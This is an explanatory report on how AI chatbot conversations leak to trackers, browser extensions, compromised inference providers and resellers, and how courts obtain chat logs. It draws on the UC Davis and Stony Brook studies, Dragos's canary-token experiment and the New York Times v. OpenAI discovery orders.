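Fifteen of the 20 sites sent outside companies a chat's web address or the identifying number within it. According to the study's table, ten sent the full address and five sent only the number. The fifteen include Gemini, which contacted only Google's domains according to the study, so 14 may be more accurate. The number contains none of the conversation, but it lets a company group everything it receives about one chat. If a site lets anyone with the address open the chat, the company could also read it.

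Some of the recipients provide customer support or find software faults rather than handle advertising. When the chat page loaded on Claude or Mistral, the support tool Intercom received the user's email address, name and internal user number, even if the user never opened the support window. On Claude, it also received the page title, which contained a word from the prompt. Character.AI sent the user's email address to Sentry, a service that records errors. Companies need such tools, but Jazlan and colleagues point out that an error report rarely needs an email address.

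Seven of the 20 chatbots offered private chats, and the researchers found no content or identity reaching a third party from them. But they started recording only when the private chat began, so they would have missed anything trackers collected while the ordinary page was loading. The finding also does not cover the three sites that sent readable conversations to Clarity, because none of them offered a private mode.

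### The Stony Brook study

Between 6 and 20 May 2026, Bekos and colleagues examined 42 platforms, including 25 general-purpose chatbots and 17 specialised in health, law or education. On the general-purpose sites, they signed up, asked about the weather in a city, asked for a dentist in a new chat, and then switched between the two chats. They accepted every cookie request and left the settings unchanged. The paper is due to appear at a security conference in 2027.

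In one study, 21 platforms sent chat titles to trackers and nine sent the user's full prompt. Both totals count the education site iAsk twice because the study lists it again among the health services, for its companion mode.

You.com leaked prompts most often, sending Google an average of 92 requests containing the user's words for each prompt. It put the prompt in the page's address, so every tracker that reported the address also reported the prompt. Because these requests repeated the same text, their number reflects how often the trackers ran rather than how much Google learned.

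Thirteen of the general-purpose chatbots leaked a title or prompt. The researchers then checked whether any company that received the conversation also received the email address from sign-up:

| Where the email address went | Number of the 13 | Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| To the same company, in the same request as the conversation | 2 | Writesonic, You.com |
| To the same company, in a separate request with a shared identifier | 4 | ChatOn, DeepSeek, Manus, ZenoChat |
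| To the same company, with no shared identifier | 2 | Kimi, PolyBuzz |
| To a different company | 3 | Character.AI, ChatGPT, QuillBot |
| To no tracker | 2 | Genspark, Grok |

Eleven of the 13 sites exposed the user's email address, but the researchers saw it directly linked to the conversation on only six. For Kimi and PolyBuzz, Google would have had to match the email address to the conversation using something less certain, such as the IP address. On ChatGPT, Google received the email address and Meta received the conversation title. Meta could still have recognised anyone who had logged in to Facebook, so the title was not necessarily anonymous.

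Most of the leaks were probably unintended. On eight of the nine platforms whose code the researchers traced in detail, trackers obtained the title with the same standard browser command they use on a shop or news site. Several privacy notices said that trackers record page views and clicks, but not that a page view on a chatbot can reveal what someone asked.

### Which actions trigger a leak

For those nine platforms, the researchers repeated the test with one action at a time. They left out ChatGPT and Grok, which had removed their trackers by then, and two character chatbots whose titles contain only the character's name.

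| What the user did | Platforms that leaked a title or prompt |
|---|---|
| Sent a prompt | 6 of 9 |
| Opened an earlier chat | 9 of 9 |
| Deleted a chat | 1 of 9 |
| Scrolled through an answer | 4 of 7 |
| Clicked an unrelated button | 4 of 7 |

Opening an earlier chat leaked its title on every service tested, because the title already existed. After a new prompt, some trackers sent their data before the service had generated a title, so they didn't receive it. Scrolling and clicking mostly leaked the same information again, and to no new recipients.

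On ZenoChat and Writesonic, Clarity copied prompts directly from the box where users typed them. On Manus, a click-logging tool recorded the title of each chat the user selected in the sidebar. Only Writesonic leaked data when a user deleted a chat, sending the chat's title to Google Analytics again.

Users therefore can't avoid these leaks by being careful about what they click. Reopening an old chat to check a detail can send it to a tracker that didn't receive it the first time.

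### Health, legal and education services

Bekos and colleagues asked health chatbots about anxiety and medication, legal chatbots about immigration status, and education chatbots for sources on a sensitive personal topic.

| Type of service | Leaked a title or prompt | Tracker requests per platform | Share of requests with a title, prompt or email address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 5 of 7 | 367 | 24% |
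| Legal | 2 of 4 | 317 | 9% |
| Health | 1 of 7 | 124 | 3% |

The health services did best by a wide margin. The six dedicated health chatbots leaked neither titles nor prompts. The paper refers to health "platforms" that leaked a prompt about anxiety and poor sleep, but its detailed results show only one, iAsk's companion mode. That leak was still serious because companion mode sent the user's email address in readable form, while most of the education and legal services sent a hash.

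AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent Meta and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, requests that contained both the chat's title and the user's email address. It made nearly all of the leaking requests from legal services, and SciSpace, a tool for reading research papers, made about 80% of those from education services. Each group had so few services that these figures depend mostly on one company's choices and are poor evidence about legal or education chatbots in general.

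### Where the studies differ

| | UC Davis | Stony Brook |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 20 popular chatbots | 25 general-purpose and 17 specialised |
| Activity on each site | One prompt, until the answer was complete | Sign-up, two prompts and switching between chats |
| Content searched for | Prompts, keywords, titles, and chat addresses and numbers | Complete prompts and complete titles |
| Private chats | Tested on seven sites | Not tested |

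In the UC Davis session, which stopped after the first answer, the only conversation data that ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek sent out was a chat's identifying number. In the longer Stony Brook sessions, all three sent chat titles, which suggests that short tests can miss much of what these sites share.

The Stony Brook study seems to have missed some leaks too. It found no titles or prompts leaking from SeaArt and only titles leaking from Genspark and ChatOn, though Clarity had received readable conversations from all three a few weeks earlier. The sites may have changed in between, or compression may have hidden the conversations, since session-replay tools often compress their data. The UC Davis group decompressed what it recorded, while the Stony Brook group describes searching for prompts and titles only in plain text and in the encoding used for web addresses.

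Both groups ran very few sessions per site, a concern raised by the reviewers of the Stony Brook paper. The results are good evidence that a particular site leaked on a particular day, but weaker evidence that a site with a clean result never leaks. Neither group tested phone apps. The Stony Brook researchers always accepted cookies, so they could not tell whether refusing them would have stopped the leaks.

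Neither study could determine what happened to the data after it left the browser. Google, Meta or Microsoft might have used a title to choose advertisements, stored it without using it, or filtered it out. Meta's terms forbid websites from sending it health information, and Google's forbid them from sending Analytics data that identifies a person, which gives both companies a reason to discard such data. Neither study had data on how many real users the leaks affected.

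Providers can fix most of these leaks without giving up analytics by keeping users' words out of page titles and URLs and hiding conversation text from session replay. TheLawGPT changed a tracker's settings after the Stony Brook researchers reported the leak. Until other providers do the same, users can install a tracker blocker, which would prevent the leaks the researchers observed.

### Advertising inside chatbots

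Jazlan and colleagues note that advertising gives a chatbot company two more reasons to track its users. The company can charge more for an ad that fits the person who sees it, and advertisers want to know whether that person later bought something.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on the Free and Go plans. It matches ads to the topic of the conversation and, if the user allows personalisation, to past chats. OpenAI promises not to give users' conversations to advertisers, and says advertisers receive totals, such as how many people saw or clicked an ad. It also said it would keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

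An advertiser can still infer what a user's chat was about when the user clicks its ad. Suppose a debt adviser pays for an ad that appears only in chats about unpaid bills. Anyone who clicks it has probably asked about unpaid bills, and if they fill in the adviser's contact form, the adviser also learns their name. This doesn't break the promise about chats, because OpenAI hasn't given the adviser any of the conversation. Keeping ads out of sensitive chats limits such inferences, but only for the subjects that OpenAI treats as sensitive.

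Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with Meta AI to help select the ads and posts that people see on Facebook and Instagram, except in the European Union, Britain and South Korea. Meta says it excludes subjects such as health, religion and politics. It doesn't need to send the conversations to another company to do this, so counting third-party trackers doesn't reveal the practice.

A chatbot company's promises about advertisers may not cover the trackers on its own website. In the Stony Brook test, Meta received ChatGPT titles through a tracker on OpenAI's site, which is separate from the ads that businesses buy in ChatGPT.

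### The lawsuits against OpenAI and Perplexity

Several users have sued over such trackers, mainly under wiretapping laws. California's Invasion of Privacy Act forbids reading a message in transit without the consent of everyone involved, or helping someone else do so. The plaintiffs argue that Meta and Google read their prompts and that the chatbot company helped by installing the trackers. The law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so one violation for each of 100,000 users would come to $500 million.

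In the first of these cases, a user sued the AI search engine Perplexity in San Francisco on 31 March 2026, claiming that its trackers gave Meta and Google full access to conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Machine Accused of Sharing Data With Meta, Google* (2026). Neither research group found evidence of this. In the UC Davis test, Perplexity sent a hashed email address to an advertising-measurement company but no conversation content, and it wasn't among the platforms that leaked titles or prompts in the Stony Brook test. But both groups ran their tests after the user sued, and Perplexity may have changed its site by then.

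Saje Lim, a California resident, brought a similar case against OpenAI on 5 May. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) describes it as one of the first of its kind in federal court. Lim withdrew the case on 13 May and can file again, according to the court record as reported in p4sc4l's *ChatGPT, Adtech, and the Legal Meaning of a Private Query*, an essay that ChatGPT wrote.

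On the same day, Bursor & Fisher sued OpenAI in San Diego on behalf of another Californian, Amargo Couture, who had asked ChatGPT about health and money while using Facebook and Google accounts in the same browser. The proposed class is everyone in the United States who has typed a query on ChatGPT's website. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI's ChatGPT secretly sent your queries to Meta and Google, lawsuit claims*, the complaint alleges that Meta and Google received conversation topics, email addresses and lasting identifiers.

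The Stony Brook results partly support this. In the same month, the researchers saw a ChatGPT title go to Meta and an email address go to Google. They did not see ChatGPT send a full prompt to either company.

OpenAI's main defence is that Couture consented by accepting terms and a privacy policy which "expressly inform users" that their prompts may go to third parties (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). OpenAI adds that the policies make no exception for health or budgeting questions (Drecksler, *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit*, 2026).

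That argument may succeed in court, but it is somewhat inconsistent with the way OpenAI promotes ChatGPT. Couture's revised complaint quotes a report in which OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" and says 40 million people a day use it for health questions. Someone who asks a health question in response to this promotion might expect OpenAI's suppliers to process it, but would hardly expect a social network to receive its title.

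Consent also depends on whether users saw the terms. In a privacy case against xAI, a federal judge found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens didn't give reasonably conspicuous notice of them, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. That ruling was about where the case should be heard and didn't involve ChatGPT's screens, so it doesn't settle whether ChatGPT users consented.

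Earlier cases about the Meta Pixel have gone both ways. In June 2026 a judge allowed a wiretap claim against an online pharmacy to proceed because the plaintiff had plausibly alleged that Meta received health information and intercepted messages in transit (Bloomberg Law, *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit*, 2026). Another judge let Facebook users sue as four groups over trackers on healthcare sites (Law360, *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*). But drivers who sued over the Pixel on the California DMV's website lost because they hadn't shown that Meta received anything personal or embarrassing (Law360, *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit*).

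By that standard, a chat title such as "Anxiety and Sleep Problems", which is personal by itself, would be much easier to present as the content of a message than a chat's identifying number. No judge had ruled on this in the Couture case by late August 2026, when Drecksler reported a tentative hearing date of 2 November.

### The Mixpanel breach

Attackers can also steal the data that a tracking company collects. In November 2025 an attacker broke into Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used on its developer website, and copied a set of customer records. Mixpanel noticed the intrusion on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI told its customers the next day.

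The records included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details, and OpenAI user and organisation IDs. They contained no chats, passwords, payment details or access keys. The main danger was phishing, since a criminal who knows that someone has an OpenAI developer account can write a convincing message about it. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned customers about phishing, but it didn't say how many people the breach affected.

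The damage would have been greater if Mixpanel had also held conversation data from the site. Six months later, the Stony Brook researchers listed Mixpanel among six companies that received both email addresses and conversation data from Writesonic. A similar theft of those records could reveal what each person had asked.

### Browser extensions that copy chats

A browser extension is a small program that a user adds to their browser, for example to block ads or translate text. An extension with permission to read a site can read everything the site displays to the user. The chatbot company is not involved and usually cannot detect it.

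Bekos and colleagues point to a report by the security company Koi about browser extensions that copied conversations from ten AI platforms. The best known, Urban VPN Proxy, promised privacy and had about six million Chrome users. Together with related extensions from the same publisher, it had more than eight million. Koi reported in December 2025 that a July update had added code to intercept data passing between the browser and sites such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The extension sent prompts, answers and timestamps to its maker's servers, even when the VPN was off. Users could stop this only by removing the extension.

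In its privacy policy, the publisher disclosed that it collected AI conversations and shared browsing data with an affiliated data company. But people who had installed the extension before July 2025 received the new code through an automatic update, and Google had given the extension a "Featured" badge in its store, so few of them would have had reason to reread the policy.

Other extensions posed as AI tools. Around the end of 2025, OX Security reported two, with a combined 900,000 users, that copied ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations and sent them out every 30 minutes.

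A chatbot's settings don't stop a browser extension from copying chats. A training opt-out applies only to the provider, and an extension can copy a private chat as easily as an ordinary one because it reads the text in the browser. Removing the extension stops further copying but doesn't delete what its maker already has. The safest course is to keep few extensions and check which have permission to read data on every website.

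## The test of AI hosts and resellers with two million planted secrets

Trackers and browser extensions copy a chat on the user's computer. Other companies may copy it later, after the app's server has sent it to a model. In 2026 the industrial security company Dragos tested whether anyone was reading prompts at that stage. Between July and November it sent nearly two million prompts containing fake secrets to widely used AI services and watched for anyone using the secrets. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Dragos's chief research officer, Moore (2026), reported break-ins at three providers, other thefts of prompts, and companies that had ignored zero-data-retention settings.

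### The companies between an app and a model

Take an invented app that drafts letters. Someone asks it for a letter to their landlord about a disability, and the request might travel like this:

1. The app's server adds its own instructions and sends the request to a router.
2. The router picks a company that offers the chosen model, for example the cheapest or the fastest.
3. That company may be a reseller, which sells access to a model that someone else runs.
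4. The reseller passes the request to an inference provider, and the reply comes back along the same route.

Developers use routers because one connection lets them switch easily between models. OpenRouter, the router most affected by the Dragos findings, advertises more than 600 models from more than 80 providers (Rašić, 2026, *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*).

A request can pass through several routers before it reaches a model. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) points out that every company along the way can see the whole prompt and reply. Encryption protects the text between companies, but each one normally decrypts it before forwarding it.

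The person writing to their landlord has agreed only to the app's terms. The app's developer has a contract with the router, and the router has one with the next company. If a reseller keeps the letter, the user can complain to the developer but usually has no contract with the reseller to enforce. Data protection law may still cover the reseller, but the user first has to find out that the reseller exists.

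A zero-data-retention setting has a similar limit. If a developer sets `provider.zdr` to true, OpenRouter sends the request only to endpoints on its zero-retention list (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). The setting affects which company receives the prompt, but that company still has to keep its promise not to retain it. Developers can also easily choose the wrong setting. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that turning off training in an OpenRouter account excludes providers that train on prompts but not those that only store them.

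### How one planted secret identifies a leak

A canary token is a fake secret planted in only one place, so any use of it shows that a person or program has read the data there. Dragos planted web links as well as working login keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The keys opened empty accounts in which Amazon logged every action.

Each secret appeared in a single prompt, and Dragos recorded the model, router and privacy setting for that prompt. When someone tried a key, Dragos could look up the prompt that contained it. The keys are too long to guess, so one attempt proves that the prompt leaked.

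The router and the host both saw the text, so a leaked key alone doesn't show which company leaked it. If keys sent to one host leak whichever router carries them, while keys sent through the same routers to other hosts stay unused, the host is the likely source. Such a pattern also makes a leak at Dragos itself unlikely, since a thief with Dragos's own list would have keys from every route.

Dragos also mapped the routes its requests took, using two methods described in KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. Each request included the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its internet address and the time. Dragos also sent slightly faulty requests, and each router wrapped the next company's error message in its own, which exposed the chain of companies. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several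 hundred of them included a system it couldn't identify.

### Break-ins at three hosting providers

Attackers were stealing data from three hosting providers, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dates from mid-July. In the largest theft, the attackers got every request from a few short periods in late October. Dragos had sent that provider a couple of hundred AWS keys during those periods, each in exactly one request.

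Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attackers were copying traffic where it first arrived at the provider. KBY Technologies rightly treats this as an interpretation, not a confirmed cause. If it is correct, the attackers could have copied those prompts even if the provider had stored nothing.

Some of the requests stolen in the other two break-ins carried a zero-retention flag. This doesn't by itself prove that those hosts broke their promise, since an attacker may have copied the text before the host could discard it.

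The thieves tried some keys within hours. They looked for stored files and further passwords, and tried to create new users to keep their access. Secrets from two of the providers turned up on one rented server, so the same attacker had probably broken into both. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) adds that on 1 November this attacker began using ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for testing break-ins, to check whether its keys still worked.

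The hosts were processing real customers' requests alongside the bait. Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those requests too (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). No one has published a count of the copied customer requests.

One host, Together AI, disclosed on 21 November that an outsider had downloaded samples of its customers' prompts, mostly from four days in June and July. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that an AI coding agent working on one of Together's public projects accidentally published a credential for the private online store where Together kept the samples. Together had collected them for software testing. The downloaded samples included five of the researchers' decoys. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt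 samples* reports that the outsider then tested secrets found in the samples.

Dragos hasn't named its three hosts, so it is unclear whether Together is one of them, although the dates fit. In the Together leak, unlike the October theft, the outsider took stored copies, so a strict no-storage policy covering those requests would have prevented the leak.

### Resellers who read their customers' prompts

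Dragos found a second kind of leak on an online marketplace for AI access that sends requests to the cheapest seller. Some sellers offered models at the lowest price, switched on request logging and collected whatever customers sent. Customers' requests already passed through these sellers' systems, so they could collect the data without breaking into anything.

The people using the planted secrets appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, on a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed them by hand to try to log in to the researchers' test servers with full administrator rights. Someone also tried several AWS keys from the same computer.

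Dragos had sent at least one of those keys through a different router, which forwarded it to the marketplace. The router was forwarding some of its traffic this way without telling customers, so a developer who had deliberately avoided the marketplace could still have had prompts read there. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it has stopped doing this.

Sellers can also change a prompt. The Hacker News reported that one seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every request. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models process, so this amounts to several hundred words that neither the app's developer nor its user wrote.

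Customers should ask how a seller can afford a low price, although a low price doesn't prove that the seller is reading prompts. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes a grey market in which sellers exploit free trials and promotional offers, then resell the access for a fraction of the official price. Buyers send their prompts through the seller's system, and some may not realise that the arrangement breaks the AI company's terms. Okta's account covers a wider market than the one Dragos tested, so the sellers Dragos caught may have obtained cheap access in other ways.

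### MiniMax and the links it opened

Dragos's third finding concerned a Chinese AI lab that it did not name at first. It later identified the lab as MiniMax, according to a Reuters report summarised in The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026).

Between July and October, MiniMax's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. Among prompts marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, the share was about two-thirds. This higher rate gives no sign that the markings protected anyone. It also doesn't show that they attracted attention, because the marked prompts may have taken different routes. MiniMax's systems also opened links in prompts that Dragos sent through American hosts that resell its models, so choosing an American company did not keep the prompts away from MiniMax.

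MiniMax said in a notice on 24 November that a security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax has switched this off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the links from those logs. It said the system recorded only links and IP addresses, and that the requests it checked showed no sign that prompts or replies had otherwise reached third parties.

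This explanation is plausible for the opened links, since companies scan links for malware. It also confirms that MiniMax stored part of what customers sent under a zero-retention setting. 송 (2026) reports in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* that the test links were opened 40 to 130 hours after the prompts were sent, so a system must have kept the links for days.

Twenty-four days after one prompt was sent, someone posted the secret link planted in it to a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, people had opened the link on three desktops and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it had access to a stored copy of the rest.

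The Hacker News concludes that this person was reading a copy of the full prompt, but a log containing only links would also explain the evidence. The people in the chat may even have been employees looking into Dragos's complaint. In either case, a link from a customer's prompt had been kept for more than three weeks and had reached several people.

In the other event, a program on another company's cloud tried to download private code repositories that the prompts had mentioned, but only when the prompts were sent to this lab's models. A scan for dangerous links wouldn't normally need to download them. MiniMax did not comment on these attempts or on the Feishu chat, according to The News International.

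China's rules for generative AI forbid providers from unlawfully keeping records that can identify a user. But the rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a developer elsewhere who uses MiniMax through an American host probably can't rely on them.

American companies also kept links. One large US provider was still visiting a secret link more than two months after Dragos included it in a single request to the provider's search service. A search service may have good reason to open a link once, but it is unclear why it would need to return months later.

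### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter announced its response on 22 November, three days after Dragos published. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter said it had removed three providers, taken 125 endpoints off its zero-retention list, and notified every customer who might have been affected. It also said that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

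OpenRouter removed some of the 125 endpoints only as a precaution, so Dragos did not catch all of them leaking. One provider can also account for many endpoints. It is unclear whether the three removed providers are the three that attackers broke into, and OpenRouter still hadn't named them by 1 December.

OpenRouter links to security notices from Together, Novita and Phala in its announcement but does not identify any of them as removed. It acknowledges that some affected providers have published nothing. A developer who received no warning therefore has no complete list to check against their own records.

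OpenRouter is now adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continually, and it is checking whether providers forward requests to other companies. It will also require validation before it restores an endpoint to the zero-retention list. These checks should catch some broken promises that a router would miss by only reading providers' policies.

Rašić argues that there was no security breach, because OpenRouter worked as designed and providers broke their promises. This explanation fits the resellers and MiniMax better than the three hosts where Dragos found intruders. Rašić advises developers to allow only the specific providers they trust. Doing so avoids unknown resellers, but a trusted host may still have intruders it doesn't know about.

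Atlas Cloud, an American company that resells MiniMax's models, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax. It told users of three of those models on its platform to treat every secret they had sent as exposed and to replace it.

### Routes where nobody used a secret

The experiment gives strong evidence of a leak whenever someone uses a token. Admissions by Together and MiniMax support parts of this evidence, so it doesn't all come from Dragos. The experiment gives much weaker evidence that the remaining routes are safe.

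Dragos averaged about 1,000 prompts for each of the roughly 2,000 routes it traced. Suppose that one route carried exactly 1,000 and nobody used any of the secrets. If each prompt had the same independent chance *p* of someone taking and using its secret, the chance of seeing no use at all would be:

(1 − *p*)^1000

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The tester could therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than three prompts in 1,000 lead to a used secret.

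Both assumptions behind this are doubtful. The October thieves took every request sent during a few short periods, so the prompts did not face independent risks. A tester who sent nothing during those periods would have found nothing, however many prompts they sent at other times.

The calculation also counts only readers who use what they find. An employee who reads a letter about someone's disability has no reason to try an AWS key in another prompt. A careful thief may avoid keys that look like bait, and a company that stores prompts for training may never open the links in them. Some readers may also use a secret only after the study has ended.

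The results also don't show how common leaks are across the industry. Dragos did not choose its routes at random, and it hasn't named the three breached hosts, so dividing three by OpenRouter's 80 providers would give a meaningless rate. The stolen AWS keys were a tiny share of the two million prompts, but that share depends on how many prompts Dragos sent to each host and when.

### What this means for ordinary users

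Dragos sent its prompts through developer interfaces, not the chat apps most people use. How far the findings apply to ordinary users depends on which companies receive their text.

| How someone uses a model | Who may receive the text | Which risks carry over |
|---|---|---|
| The model maker's own app | The model maker and its suppliers | Break-ins and broken promises, but normally no outside router or reseller |
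| A wrapper app, or a product with an AI feature | The app's developer and possibly a router, reseller and host | All three kinds of leak |
| A developer account with a router | The router and any company it forwards to | All three, which Dragos tested directly |

Someone who types into ChatGPT or Claude on the company's own website avoids most of the chain of hosts and resellers. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, Dragos considers dealing directly with the service's provider to be the option with the least exposure. The experiment provides little evidence about whether such companies honour consumer settings such as temporary chat or deletion. Researchers could test these in the same way by pasting unique links into ordinary accounts.

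Users of other products have less control, as a separate incident in November 2026 showed. Notion, which makes note-taking software, used the inference provider Fireworks AI to run some of its models and to sort chats for a feature called Insights. Attackers broke into Fireworks and obtained transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI assistant. It was the second hack Fireworks had reported in weeks, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

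The first reports understated the damage. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives the sequence:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 November | Fireworks told Notion about the intrusion, and Notion found only artificial test data in the affected files |
| 3–4 November | Notion disconnected from Fireworks and deleted its data there |
| 6 November | Fireworks warned that attackers might also have reached customer data |
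| 8 November | Fireworks confirmed which data the attackers had accessed |
| 9 November | Notion contacted the affected customers |

The theft affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, the shared areas where teams keep their documents. Most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from, as Arghire (2026) also reports in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*.

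The missing labels gave users some protection, though less if they had named themselves or their employer in a chat. "Unattributable" describes only what the thief could see. Notion could offer affected customers a copy of their own exposed data, so it evidently had some way to match at least part of it to workspaces.

Notion advised affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into the assistant. This makes the stolen ones useless, but users can't replace a medical history or a complaint about a manager. To protect that kind of information, they have to leave it out of their prompts or use a service whose host can't read it, such as one that uses confidential computing.

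## The New York Times case and the use of chat logs in court

Even a provider with good security may have to hand over chats if a court orders it to. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. Judges in that case first ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, and later ordered it to give the newspaper's side 20 million conversations from people who were not involved in the dispute.

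### What each legal demand can reach

| Demand | Who approves it | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation order | A judge | Data the provider would otherwise delete, which stays with the provider |
| Civil discovery order | A judge, usually after one side refuses the other's request | Relevant evidence that a party to the lawsuit holds, if the burden is proportionate |
| Subpoena | Usually a lawyer, prosecutor or grand jury, with no judge reviewing it first | Records held by a person or company, including one outside the case |
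| Search warrant | A judge who finds probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | The contents of the accounts or devices it names |

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what email and similar services may disclose. Police can get a customer's name and payment details with a subpoena, but in practice they need a warrant for what the customer wrote. OpenAI's published policy makes the same distinction between account details and chats. The Act also generally bars a service from giving message contents to private litigants, even under subpoena. Congress wrote the Act with messages between people in mind, and whether it covers conversations with a chatbot is unsettled.

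The Times didn't need a subpoena, because OpenAI was the defendant and had to answer discovery requests directly. Litigants and police can often get chats without going through the provider. A spouse in a divorce can demand that the other export their own chat history, and police can read chats on a phone they have lawfully searched.

### The order to keep deleted chats

Several other publishers joined the Times, including the New York Daily News and Ziff Davis. They claim that OpenAI copied millions of articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes repeats the text to users. Any proof of the second claim would be in the conversation logs.

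In January 2025 the publishers asked Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the case, to make OpenAI keep all of its logs. She refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected that users had chosen to delete their chats and that privacy laws gave them the right to do so. By May OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would set those chats aside voluntarily, and the publishers had given Wang figures suggesting that a significant number of chats had been deleted. Wang's *Order* (2025), dated 13 May, required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law required the deletion.

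In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Lightcap (2025), explained which accounts this affected.

| Covered | Exempt |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu |
| Developer accounts without zero data retention | Developer accounts with zero data retention |

If a Plus user deleted a chat about a pregnancy test in June 2025, the chat disappeared from the sidebar as usual. OpenAI would normally have erased it within 30 days, but instead had to move it to a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open. Customers with zero data retention were protected because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve.

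OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Order* (2025) of 16 May records that she refused but left OpenAI free to ask again. OpenAI then went to Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, who left the preservation order in place on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some people delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

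If even a small group of users deletes chats containing copied articles, the remaining chats will understate the copying, though most people who delete a chat surely have other reasons.

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025. The two sides agreed the terms, and Wang approved them on 9 October in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). OpenAI must still keep what it had already preserved, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also keep preserving chats from accounts linked to website domains that the publishers listed, wherever those users are.

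Lightcap describes the remaining store as limited data from April to September 2025. The data begins before the order, probably because chats that users deleted in mid-April were still within their 30-day deletion period when Wang signed it. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would not turn this store over to anyone "at this time".

### Why the publishers got 20 million conversations

The chats that OpenAI did hand over came mainly from a different set. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), they date from December 2022 to November 2024 and exclude business, education and developer accounts.

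The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025 the parties disagreed about the terms. The publishers wanted the entire sample, while OpenAI said it had offered only to search the sample and produce the relevant chats.

In an objection filed with Judge Stein, OpenAI (2025) relied on the publishers' estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations had a particular connection to their claims. In a sample of 20 million, that is 200 to 1,200 conversations. The rest would include intimate letters and questions about immigration status and personal finances, written by people who had no chance to object. OpenAI proposed searching for the publishers' text and using statistics about the remaining chats instead of the chats themselves.

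OpenAI also pointed out that de-identification leaves private details in place, as the donated ChatGPT histories confirm. It accused Wang of inconsistency because she had refused to make the Times produce its employees' chats with an AI tool. That was a fair point about privacy, but the Times had also claimed a reporter's privilege, which ordinary users can't do.

The News Plaintiffs (2025), as the publishers call themselves in the case, told Wang that privacy was "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence. A Times spokesperson quoted in Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy* accused OpenAI of misleading its users. The publishers had a practical reason to distrust a search that OpenAI would help design. A search for exact wording can also miss a close paraphrase.

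Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in November 2025, and on 3 December she refused to reconsider. She reasoned that chats reproducing articles were relevant to the publishers' claims, and that the others were relevant to OpenAI's defence that people use ChatGPT for legitimate purposes. The 99.99% of chats that OpenAI called irrelevant could therefore support its defence at trial, and the publishers were entitled to test that evidence.

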